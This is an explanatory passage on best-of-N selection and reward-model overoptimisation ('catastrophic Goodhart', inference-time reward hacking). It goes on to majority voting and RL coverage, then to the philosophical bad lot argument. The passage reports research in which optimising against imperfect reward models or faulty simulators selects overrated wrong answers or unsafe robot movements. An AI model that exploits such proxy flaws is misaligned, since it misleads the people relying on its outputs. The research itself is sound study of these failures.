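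- Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. The ratio is [(3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²)]², which approaches 1 as s grows. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 says almost nothing about whether the answer is correct.

With σ and b both equal to 1, the chance that an answer is correct is:

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
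|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 79% | 23% | 22% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 23% | 16% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 23% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 23% | 10.4% |

Under all three error distributions, the winning score rises without limit as the list gets longer. The chance that the winner is correct therefore approaches 100% with normal errors, 23% with Laplace errors and 10% with heavy-tailed errors. A random pick would also be correct 10% of the time.

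The argument extends to any bounded range of true values. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density p(x) falls when x is very large. An extreme score multiplies the probability of each true value v by exp(λv), and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. For normal errors, λ is infinite, so all the probability moves to the best possible value. For Laplace errors with scale b, λ is 1/b, so better values become more likely but the others remain possible. For heavy-tailed errors, λ is 0, so the probabilities don't change and the winner is worth no more on average than a random pick.

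These are limits for very long lists, and the winner may approach them slowly. With normal errors and true values spread evenly up to a maximum, the winner's average shortfall from that maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln N), so squaring the number of answers, N, removes only about 30% of it. With heavy-tailed errors, a short list can work best. Gui, Shao and colleagues calculate that 11 answers is the best number when half the answers are correct and the errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

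They also identify which independent errors are always safe. If the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards, as with normal and Laplace errors, a higher score never means a lower expected true value, so lengthening the list cannot make the winner worse on average. For any other error in their model, there is some pair of true values for which a higher score sometimes means a lower expected value. If even a tiny proportion of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normal, the winner's expected true value eventually falls back to the average as the list grows, though the decline may begin only when the list is extremely long.

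In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved the central contrast by considering all options that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a much lighter tail, the average true value of these options falls back to the average for all options. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail instead falls faster than an exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues credit this work, and their bounded model adds the plateau between the two outcomes.

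### When the worst options have the largest errors

Normal errors are safe in these results only because they are independent of true value. Suppose 10% of answers are correct and every error is normal and averages zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. The odds become:

odds of being correct, given s = (1/9) × 2 × exp(s²/8 − (s − 1)²/2)

An answer with a score of 1 has a 20% chance of being correct, twice that of a random answer. The chance falls to about 8% at a score of 3 and less than 2% at 4. When the score s is large, the terms in s² decide the result, and they depend only on the two standard deviations. The advantage of being correct appears only in a term proportional to s, which is too small to compensate, so the highest-scoring answer on a long enough list is almost certainly wrong.

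Gui, Shao and colleagues consider true values in a bounded range, with normally distributed errors whose size varies smoothly with true value and has a single peak. They prove that as the list grows, the winner's true value approaches the value where the errors are largest. If that value is below average, picking the highest score eventually becomes worse than picking at random. For example, if plans are worth between −10 and 5 and the standard deviation of the error is proportional to the size of the gain or loss, the winner from a long enough list will be worth almost −10. Ordinary checks can miss this problem, since the score still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83 in one of their simulated failures.

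Kwa and colleagues give another example in which unbiased errors spoil the result. True values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores are exact except for true values between −1 and 1, where they have a normal error with a variance of 4. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 10. The average true value of the top scorers should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a high score than one worth 0, and with normal errors this advantage grows as the score rises. Their broader point still holds, since the average would grow without limit if the errors were independent of the true values.

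Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. If those errors were also independent of true value, strong optimisation should keep improving the answers, but earlier experiments had found that it eventually makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on true value, perhaps because features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They acknowledge other explanations, such as heavy-tailed errors that their search for high-scoring text missed.

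### Why a penalty on divergence may not help

Kwa and colleagues also prove that penalizing KL divergence during training cannot prevent the problem when the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

To see why, suppose the chance that a base-model answer scores above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average score is then 2. Suppose a new model scores above 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the base model. Answers above 10,000 have an average score of 20,000, so the new model's average is about 22, although its divergence from the base model is only about 0.01. If it instead scores above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 attempts, its average is still about 22 and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. Nearly all of its answers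 are still like the base model's, so the average true value hardly changes if true values are bounded.

Normal scores don't allow this. With a divergence of 0.01, a model can raise its average score by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which may also improve true value. They also note that a bounded reward would prevent the problem, though limits have a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to account for enormous losses.

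Compressing the scores into a limited range doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks if the scores stay in the same order. Model B's faulty answer would still come first if its score were 1.01 instead of 50.

### Does true value have to fall?

Increasing N, the number of options on the list, is one way to select more strongly for a high score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards higher scores. They prove (Theorem 1) that if true value is bounded and never negative, then as selection gets stronger, the average true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

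Khalaf and colleagues' theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" allows four outcomes: true value may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Despite the theorem's title, true value need not decline, and a separate argument has to establish which outcome applies to a particular score.

As stated, the theorem is also too general. Suppose an answer is correct exactly when its score is in the top 0.1%, or in the top half but not the top 10%. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer with probability 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

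| N | Winner correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 45 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The success rate rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more limited result that allows for this. The graph for best-of-N cannot have more turning points than a graph of the average true value of answers at each score rank. When the score-rank graph rises to a single peak, so does the best-of-N graph, and a developer can stop adding answers as soon as one more brings no gain. In the example above, a developer who followed that rule would stop at three answers and miss the near-perfect results at 10,000.

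### A loss that no selection method can avoid

A better selection method can't fully compensate for a poor reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model by its mean squared error on the base model's answers. They define a selection method's loss as the difference in average true value between its output and that of a better model.

The size of the loss depends on how rarely the base model gives the better model's answers. The *coverage coefficient*, C, measures this, with larger values meaning poorer coverage. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better model's answers. If the better model always gives one particular answer and the base model gives it 1% of the time, C is 1/0.01, or 100.

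For any selection method and any coefficient from 16 up to the largest that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases:

loss ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

If C is 100 and the mean squared error is 0.0025, the loss is at least ¼ × √0.25, or 0.125. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is an eighth of the range.

The square root reflects how large the error on a rare answer can be even when the average error is small. If the base model gives an answer 1% of the time, a score that is off by 0.5 adds only 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, to the mean squared error. A reward model that looks accurate on average could therefore give a badly wrong score to the one answer worth choosing, and the selection method cannot detect the error. The bound describes the worst case, and the loss may be much smaller if the errors are on other answers.

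Huang and colleagues also give an upper bound for best-of-N. If R is the highest possible true value and N is large enough compared with C, then:

loss ≤ constant × [R × C × ln(R / mean squared error) / N + √(N × mean squared error)]

The part divided by N shrinks as the list gets longer, because the list is more likely to include a good answer. The square root grows, because a longer list also gives best-of-N more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. The bound leaves the constant unspecified, but setting it to 1 shows the pattern. With R = 1, C = 10 and a mean squared error of one in a million, the values are:

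| N | Missing good answers | Score errors | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.170 |
| 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.098 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.318 |

Even with the best choice of N, this bound shrinks only with the cube root of the mean squared error, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the unavoidable loss shrinks with the square root. If the mean squared error were 1,000 times smaller, the unavoidable loss would be about 32 times smaller, but the best-of-N bound would be only about 10 times smaller. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly, and they propose another method that avoids the problem.

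Best-of-N does better when the probability ratio stays below a moderate limit for every answer, not just on average. With a well-chosen N, its loss then also shrinks with the square root, apart from a logarithmic factor. The example with a single good answer meets this condition, because the better model gives only that answer and its ratio is 100.

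## Do language models answer better when they choose from more attempts?

A language model is more likely to get a question right at least once if it tries many times. The system still has to pick out a right attempt, and a longer list doesn't always make that easier. As the number of attempts grows, it therefore matters both how likely it is that some attempt is right and how likely the system is to select a right one.

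### The repeated-sampling formula

Suppose each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one attempt is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 10%, the formula gives a 65% chance that at least one of 10 attempts is right, and a 99.5% chance for 50. A system that picked an attempt at random would be right only 10% of the time, while one with a perfect verifier would match the formula. Most selectors fall in between, and the accuracy they lose compared with a perfect verifier is the generation-verification gap described earlier. A selector that favours wrong answers can do worse than a random pick.

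The formula describes a single question. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average p across a test with many questions gives too high a figure. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of half the questions and no chance on the rest. The average p is 25%, for which the formula gives 94% with ten attempts, but the model can never solve more than half the questions.

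Coverage also grows more slowly when questions differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 50% chance of solving any question, each extra attempt halves the share of unsolved questions. If that chance is instead spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, the unsolved share after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), so halving it requires about doubling the total number of attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this slow growth as the number of attempts rose by several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every fault had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 82%. A fault counts towards the 56% if any of the 250 edits works, and picking that edit requires a reliable test. In a passage that Bay and Yearick quote, Brown and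 colleagues report that majority voting and reward models stop improving after several hundred attempts.

A programming system can keep generating code until some of it passes the tests. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl and colleagues, points out that unit tests and language-model judges also pass some wrong answers. This matters most when right answers are rare, as in the earlier example of a lenient test suite. If the tests pass every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones, the first attempt to pass is right 95% of the time when half of all attempts are right, but only 17% of the time when 1% are. Raising the limit on attempts doesn't change these figures. It produces a passing answer for more questions, but the questions that take the most attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a passing answer is least reliable.

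### Majority voting

When answers are easy to compare, as numbers are, a system can return the most common one without a verifier. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, scores each answer by the number of attempts that reached it and takes the argmax. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.

Extra votes make the result more predictable. Suppose a model can give A different answers to a question, and its most common answer is more probable than any other by at least γ. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that:

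P(the vote returns the most common answer) ≥ 1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Nγ²/2)

This follows from comparing the most common answer with each rival. Each attempt raises its margin over a given rival by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the average change is at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this rival catches up is at most exp(−Nγ²/2). By the union bound, the chance that any of the A − 1 rivals catches up is at most (A − 1)exp(−Nγ²/2). With ten possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 400 attempts return the most common answer at least 99.7% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, the same guarantee takes 1,600 attempts.

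The proof applies whether the most common answer is right or wrong. For example, a model might face two questions with two possible answers each, and give the right answer 60% of the time on the easier question and 40% of the time on the harder one.

| Attempts | Vote right, easier question | Vote right, harder question | Some attempt right, harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
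| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99.9% |

With more attempts at the harder question, at least one is almost certain to be right, but the right answer is also almost certain to lose the vote. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would score 50% throughout the table, even though the result for every question changes with the number of attempts.

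With enough attempts, the accuracy of voting therefore settles at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the *modal ceiling*. They measured it using published records of repeated attempts at two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH-500 (harder competition problems).

| Test and model | Attempts | One attempt right | Vote right | Some attempt right |
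|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting clearly beat a single attempt in all three cases. On MATH-500, its accuracy levelled off after about 64 attempts. The harm the paper's title refers to affects individual questions, and in these records the gains on other questions outweighed it.

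Voting also works on many questions that the model usually gets wrong. The model got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, yet voting solved 45%. On the other problems that voting solved, the wrong attempts were spread over many answers, so the right answer could win with a small share of the vote.

Bay and Yearick describe another ceiling, which affects how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's average accuracy. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. If the correlation between two such attempts is ρ, then N attempts per question give as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

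N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

This number never exceeds 1/ρ. In the records with 10,000 attempts, ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so they were worth only about two independent attempts. A developer can get a better estimate by adding questions instead of attempts. The formula also applies to a panel of different models whose mistakes overlap. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models with an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two independent votes.

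Voting on longer texts requires a way to decide which answers agree. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) grouped answers by meaning for 120 open-ended prompts. For a typical prompt, nearly all the answers had the same meaning, so there was little to choose between. Voting raised the average quality rating by 0.22 points, about a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation. A simpler voting rule without the grouping did equally well, so the lack of variety among the answers seems to have limited the gain more than the choice of rule did.

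### Choosing with a reward model

A reward model can score a rare answer above a common one, which lets it exceed the modal ceiling but also lets it select a wrong answer that the model hardly ever gives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the best-known early study of this risk. To avoid collecting vast numbers of human ratings, they used one reward model's labels as the "gold standard" in place of human judgements. They then optimised answers against other reward models that served as imperfect proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, both with best-of-N and with training on the proxy's scores. Since the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment measured how far two models diverged and did not test how people would have judged the answers.

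Maths problems allow a direct check against the correct answer. Huang and colleagues, whose bounds on best-of-N appear in the previous section, generated 20,000 answers to each question and drew smaller samples from them. When they scored the answers with OASST, the smallest of four reward models, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell for several base models as the samples grew, while the scores of the selected answers kept rising.

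The next table gives the paper's results for one base model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 answers per question. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and the results here are for its maths and chemistry questions.

| Test | OASST (1.4B parameters) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
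| MMLU | −5.6% | +7.6% | +25.4% | +16.2% |
| MATH | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |

Ten of the twelve combinations were still more accurate than the base model after a search through thousands of answers. Both losses came from OASST, and the one on MMLU is uncertain because its margin of error is 5.5 points. However, the table would not show a decline if accuracy peaked at a smaller N and then fell to a level still above the base model's.

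Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for such peaks in a controlled test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the curves showed a statistically supported decline.

In one test, accuracy on MATH-500 clearly declined when a reward model called Tulu-3 8B scored the answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256, with a 95% interval of 3 to 9 points. Two further tests count against the missing question as the explanation. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual conversation layout, the peak moved to N = 96 and the later drop was less than 1 point, which could be chance. Pairing answers with the wrong questions also produced no statistically supported decline.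 The first test's change of layout may therefore have caused much of the failure, and few developers would use a reward model that way.

Their broader survey covered 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 pairings, with 32 answers per prompt from four base models. In six pairings, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks. Accuracy clearly declined in four of them:

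| Reward model | Best N | Fall in accuracy by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus followed the familiar pattern, in which results improve and then worsen as the number of attempts grows. With the other three reward models, choosing the higher-scoring of two programs was already worse than choosing one at random. One of those three, Nemotron, is by far the largest of the four, so size alone doesn't prevent this failure.

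### Choosing a robot's movements

A wrong selection can do more immediate harm when the options are physical actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The model repeatedly proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, scored it for safety and progress, and sent the highest-scoring sequence to the arm.

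The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each and introduced three faults into the scoring simulator. One added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. Another made the simulated arm respond too weakly, and the third made it respond too strongly. The environment in which the robot acted stayed accurate. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

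| Tasks | N | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, accurate simulator | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, faulty simulators | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human-safety group, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Averaged over all the tasks, choosing from more movements still helped, but the faults removed nearly half of the gain in safe completions and most of the reduction in violations. Khattar and colleagues picked out the last two rows because they showed strong declines. The soda result, a fall from five successes to one, rests on only ten runs at each N.

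To examine how the faults caused harm in single decisions, they took saved decisions from the runs with position errors and applied a rule that allowed only movements the simulator predicted to be safe. The rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75. A longer list created more chances for the simulator to wrongly predict that a dangerous movement was safe. A stricter filter based on the same predictions would not have caught these mistakes.

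They also tried *soft selection*, which picks movements at random but favours those with high scores. The probability of picking a movement is proportional to exp(β × score/σ), where σ reflects how much the candidates' scores usually vary. A β of 0 ignores the scores, and a very large β gives the argmax. With 75 candidates, the best of the four settings they tried gave these results:

| Fault | Safe completion, argmax | Safe completion, soft selection |
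|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) |
| Arm too responsive | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) |
| Position errors | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) |

Violations also fell in all three cases. But each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, and reporting the best of four settings tends to exaggerate the gain, for the same reason that a winning score exceeds its true value. The best setting also differed between faults, and a developer wouldn't normally know which fault a simulator had. Two of the soft selection results are higher than the 49.8% for argmax with an accurate simulator. This could be chance, or the score could be a poor guide to finishing the task because it covers only the next five control steps.

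### How common is decline?

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they count. Huang and colleagues show that accuracy can fall from its peak, but most of their combinations still end up more accurate than a single answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues found supported declines in only 4 of 65 pairings (6%), but all 4 were among the 13 programming pairings (31%). Khattar and colleagues deliberately created faults and still found declines only in some groups of tasks.

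List length also matters, because a fault found in very few answers has little effect until the list is long. The survey stopped at 32 answers, so its low rate is good evidence only about short lists.

Accuracy in these experiments usually rises with the first few dozen attempts and then levels off. Accuracy below that of a single attempt is uncommon and occurs mostly with reward models that rank answers poorly. Gui, Shao and colleagues found that a reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which pairings would benefit from limiting the number of attempts about as well as their own measure of its top scores did. The 6% figure isn't the risk for a system in use today, because the studies tested mostly small or older models, often on questions with short answers that are easy to check, and none sampled the systems that companies run.

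### Does reinforcement learning narrow the choice?

Reinforcement learning (RL), the training on reward described earlier, makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt. It may also make the model's answers less varied, which would leave fewer different answers to choose from. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) credits Yue and colleagues (2025) with first reporting that a base model can solve more problems than its RL-trained version when both get enough attempts.

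Hayes and colleagues compared RL with *evolution strategies*, a method that randomly changes a model's parameters, tests the altered copies and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they counted the problems that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only the base model solved (lost).

| Test | RL: gained | RL: lost | Evolution strategies: gained | Evolution strategies: lost |
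|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Olympiad Bench | 33 | 49 | 56 | 15 |
| Minerva | 16 | 40 | 22 | 6 |

On more than a quarter of the 106 problems that the RL model lost, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time, which voting cannot correct. With many attempts, voting with the RL model was less accurate than voting with the base model on two of the three tests. Hayes and colleagues are developing evolution strategies themselves. Another team trained the public RL model used in this comparison, so the two models may differ in more than the training method.

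RL can make a model lose a right answer because the answer rarely appears during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were mostly on problems the base model solved only occasionally. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight training attempts only 8% of the time, but 256 attempts after training would find it 92% of the time if its probability stayed the same. Training therefore seldom rewards the answer, and rewards for other answers can lower its probability. In that paper, keeping the model close to the base model on these problems preserved the rare answers.

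*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit on learning new behaviour. A model that already produced the rewarded behaviour about 3.5% of the time learned it after a delay of 40 training steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can also increase the share of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train two models on 48,000 maths problems and gave them 1,024 attempts at each test question. The trained models usually solved fewer maths problems than the base models. But on BoxNet, a task outside the training data that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and the success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. Adding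 5,000 programming problems to the same model's training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

The same kind of training can have both effects. Suppose a model uses method A on 90% of its attempts and method B on 10%, and 95% of the questions need A while the rest need B. With 64 attempts, the model will almost certainly try B at least once. If training cuts the use of B to 0.1%, accuracy on a single attempt rises from 86% to 95%, but the chance of trying B in 64 attempts falls to 6%. If training instead raised the use of another method from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of trying it in 64 attempts would rise from 6% to 73%.

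Cheng and colleagues found signs of such shifts when they compared the base and RL models on 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may be new to the model, but the base model could also have used them too rarely to show up in 16 answers.

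On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL-trained models stayed clearly ahead for up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that RL mostly helps models recall facts they already know. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained a model with random rewards and tested it on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment. Its coverage, the share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts, rose from 56% to 87%. Rewarding correct predictions instead gave about the same coverage but a higher success rate on single attempts (37% vs. 30%). So a rise in coverage after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

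Researchers also disagree about what a change in coverage means. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training has extended what a model can do if the trained model solves problems the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage at a fixed number of attempts can rise even when training only makes an existing method more common. The two accounts differ over whether an answer that would take a million attempts to find counts as one the base model can produce.

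For someone who only wants good answers, that distinction matters less than the number of attempts and the quality of the selector. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, RL models beat their base models on a single attempt, and the base models overtook them only with many attempts, if at all. A base model's rare right answers are among the hardest to use, because they lose a majority vote and reach the user only if a verifier or reward model can identify them.

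## What if the right answer is not on the list?

Even a perfect verifier can't select a right answer that is missing from the list. Philosophers of science have long studied the same problem, since scientists can also choose only among theories someone has thought of.

### The bad lot argument

*Inference to the best explanation* means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén describes someone who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall and finds some cheese missing. The person considers only three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but the likely culprit is a mouse, which isn't on the list.

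In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to this kind of inference on the ground that "our selection may be the best of a bad lot". A ranking shows only that the winner beats its listed rivals. To believe the winner is to consider it more likely true than false, and this requires a prior belief that the truth is probably on the list. If at most one hypothesis can be true, the calculation is:

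P(winner is true) = P(truth is on the list) × P(winner is true, given that the truth is on the list)

If the truth is on the list with probability 0.4, and the top-scoring hypothesis has 90% of the probability shared among the listed hypotheses, its overall probability is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. It is therefore probably false, even though it is far more probable than any other hypothesis on the list.

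| Chance that the truth is listed | Winner's share 60% | Winner's share 90% | Winner's share 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The probability that the winner is true is its share among the listed hypotheses multiplied by the probability that the truth is on the list. Better evidence about the listed hypotheses can raise the winner's share, but the result can never exceed the probability that the truth is listed. A winner with a 90% share is more likely true than false only if that probability is above about 56%.

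None of this shows that the truth is usually missing from the list. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, reads the argument as resting partly on numbers: people can formulate only a few hypotheses, while infinitely many possible ones would fit the same data, so the truth is more likely to be among those nobody has considered. But infinitely many hypotheses can have a small total probability. If the first unlisted hypothesis has a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and each later one half as much as the one before, they total only 1%. To judge whether a particular list is bad, we need evidence about how often such lists include the truth.

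### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available at the time. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

Stanford's main examples are 19th-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and help form the same part in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. August Weismann later proposed that different cells receive different portions of the hereditary material as the body develops. Stanford argues that Weismann overlooked the possibility that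 cells keep the full set and use different parts of it. Both men carefully compared the theories they knew, but the better theory wasn't among them.

Stanford's argument in effect estimates coverage from past cases. If a historian examined 20 old disputes and found that the theory scientists now accept was missing from the list in 12 of them, that would suggest a coverage of 40%, as in the example above. The estimate depends on which disputes the historian picks. A few case studies from one field are not a random sample, and low coverage for theories about unseen mechanisms is little guide to the coverage of a detective's list of five suspects in a locked house. Coverage may also be higher today because scientists have better instruments and far more colleagues to suggest alternatives, though earlier scientists could have made the same argument.

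An AI system can directly record how often its list includes the right answer. For example, a medical program that lists five possible diagnoses could log how often the diagnosis doctors finally confirmed was among the five. But if doctors test only for the listed diseases, they will seldom discover when all five were wrong, and the log will overstate how often the list includes the right diagnosis.

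### Replies to the argument

Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, gave two replies, and Dellsén rejects both. The first is that a list can always include the truth, because either a hypothesis or its denial must be true. Suppose someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "There was a burglary" and "there was no burglary" cover every possibility, so if the first explains the scene better, it seems we should accept it. Dellsén objects that the denial explains nothing about the lock or the furniture. Any hypothesis that explains the evidence would explain it better than its own denial, so the prank in the story about the cheese would pass this test too.

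Lipton foresaw the difficulty of comparing the burglary with "there was no burglary" and suggested doing it indirectly. If a rival explanation beats the burglary, then "there was no burglary" beats it too, because the rival implies that there was none. If a more specific story, such as a burglary at 3 p.m., beats "there was no burglary", then so does burglary in general. Dellsén points out that the first method works only when the list already has something better than the burglary, so it can never support the current winner. The second method still requires comparing an explanation with a bare denial.

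Lipton's second reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists rank theories reliably. Lipton argues that they could not do this if their background theories were badly false. Scientists arrived at those background theories by proposing and ranking earlier candidates, so they must be good at proposing true ones. Dellsén answers that "reliable" has two meanings. Reliable ranking can mean ordering theories by how well the available evidence supports them, which people can do even when that evidence is misleading and their background theories are false. Geologists who rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early 20th century arguably ranked the theories correctly by the evidence they had. Reliable ranking can also mean putting the theory closest to the truth first. That would require sound background theories, but a critic has no reason to grant that scientists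 can do it.

Factorisation is another example of why a system that ranks options well may not be able to propose good ones. A laptop can check the factors of a number that no existing computer could factorise.

Jonah Schupbach replied that the problem is poor input, not the form of inference. A valid deduction can also give a false conclusion from false premises, and nobody counts that against deduction. Dellsén answered that the premises in the cheese story are true, since the noises did occur and the prank is the best of the three explanations. Valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but here true premises lead to a very improbable one.

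A defender could instead judge the inference on the assumption that at least one listed hypothesis is true. Dellsén shows that this standard is too lenient. Suppose an informant has made ten claims and nine were false. If we assume that at least one of the ten is true, the tenth must be true, so the informant's errors become a reason to trust it. Schupbach's distinction between form and input still helps find a fault, because it matches the earlier distinction between ranking errors and coverage errors.

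Shaffer argues that van Fraassen applies an ideal standard that only someone who knew every possible hypothesis could meet. He says that, by standards suited to real people, it is rational to accept the best explanation anyone has formulated and drop it when a better one appears. But he grants here that the truth is more likely to be off the list than on it. If so, the highest-scoring option has a probability below 50%, and calling it likely is a mistake even by those standards. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, adds that scientists may be right to give the best available theory special attention without being justified in believing it.

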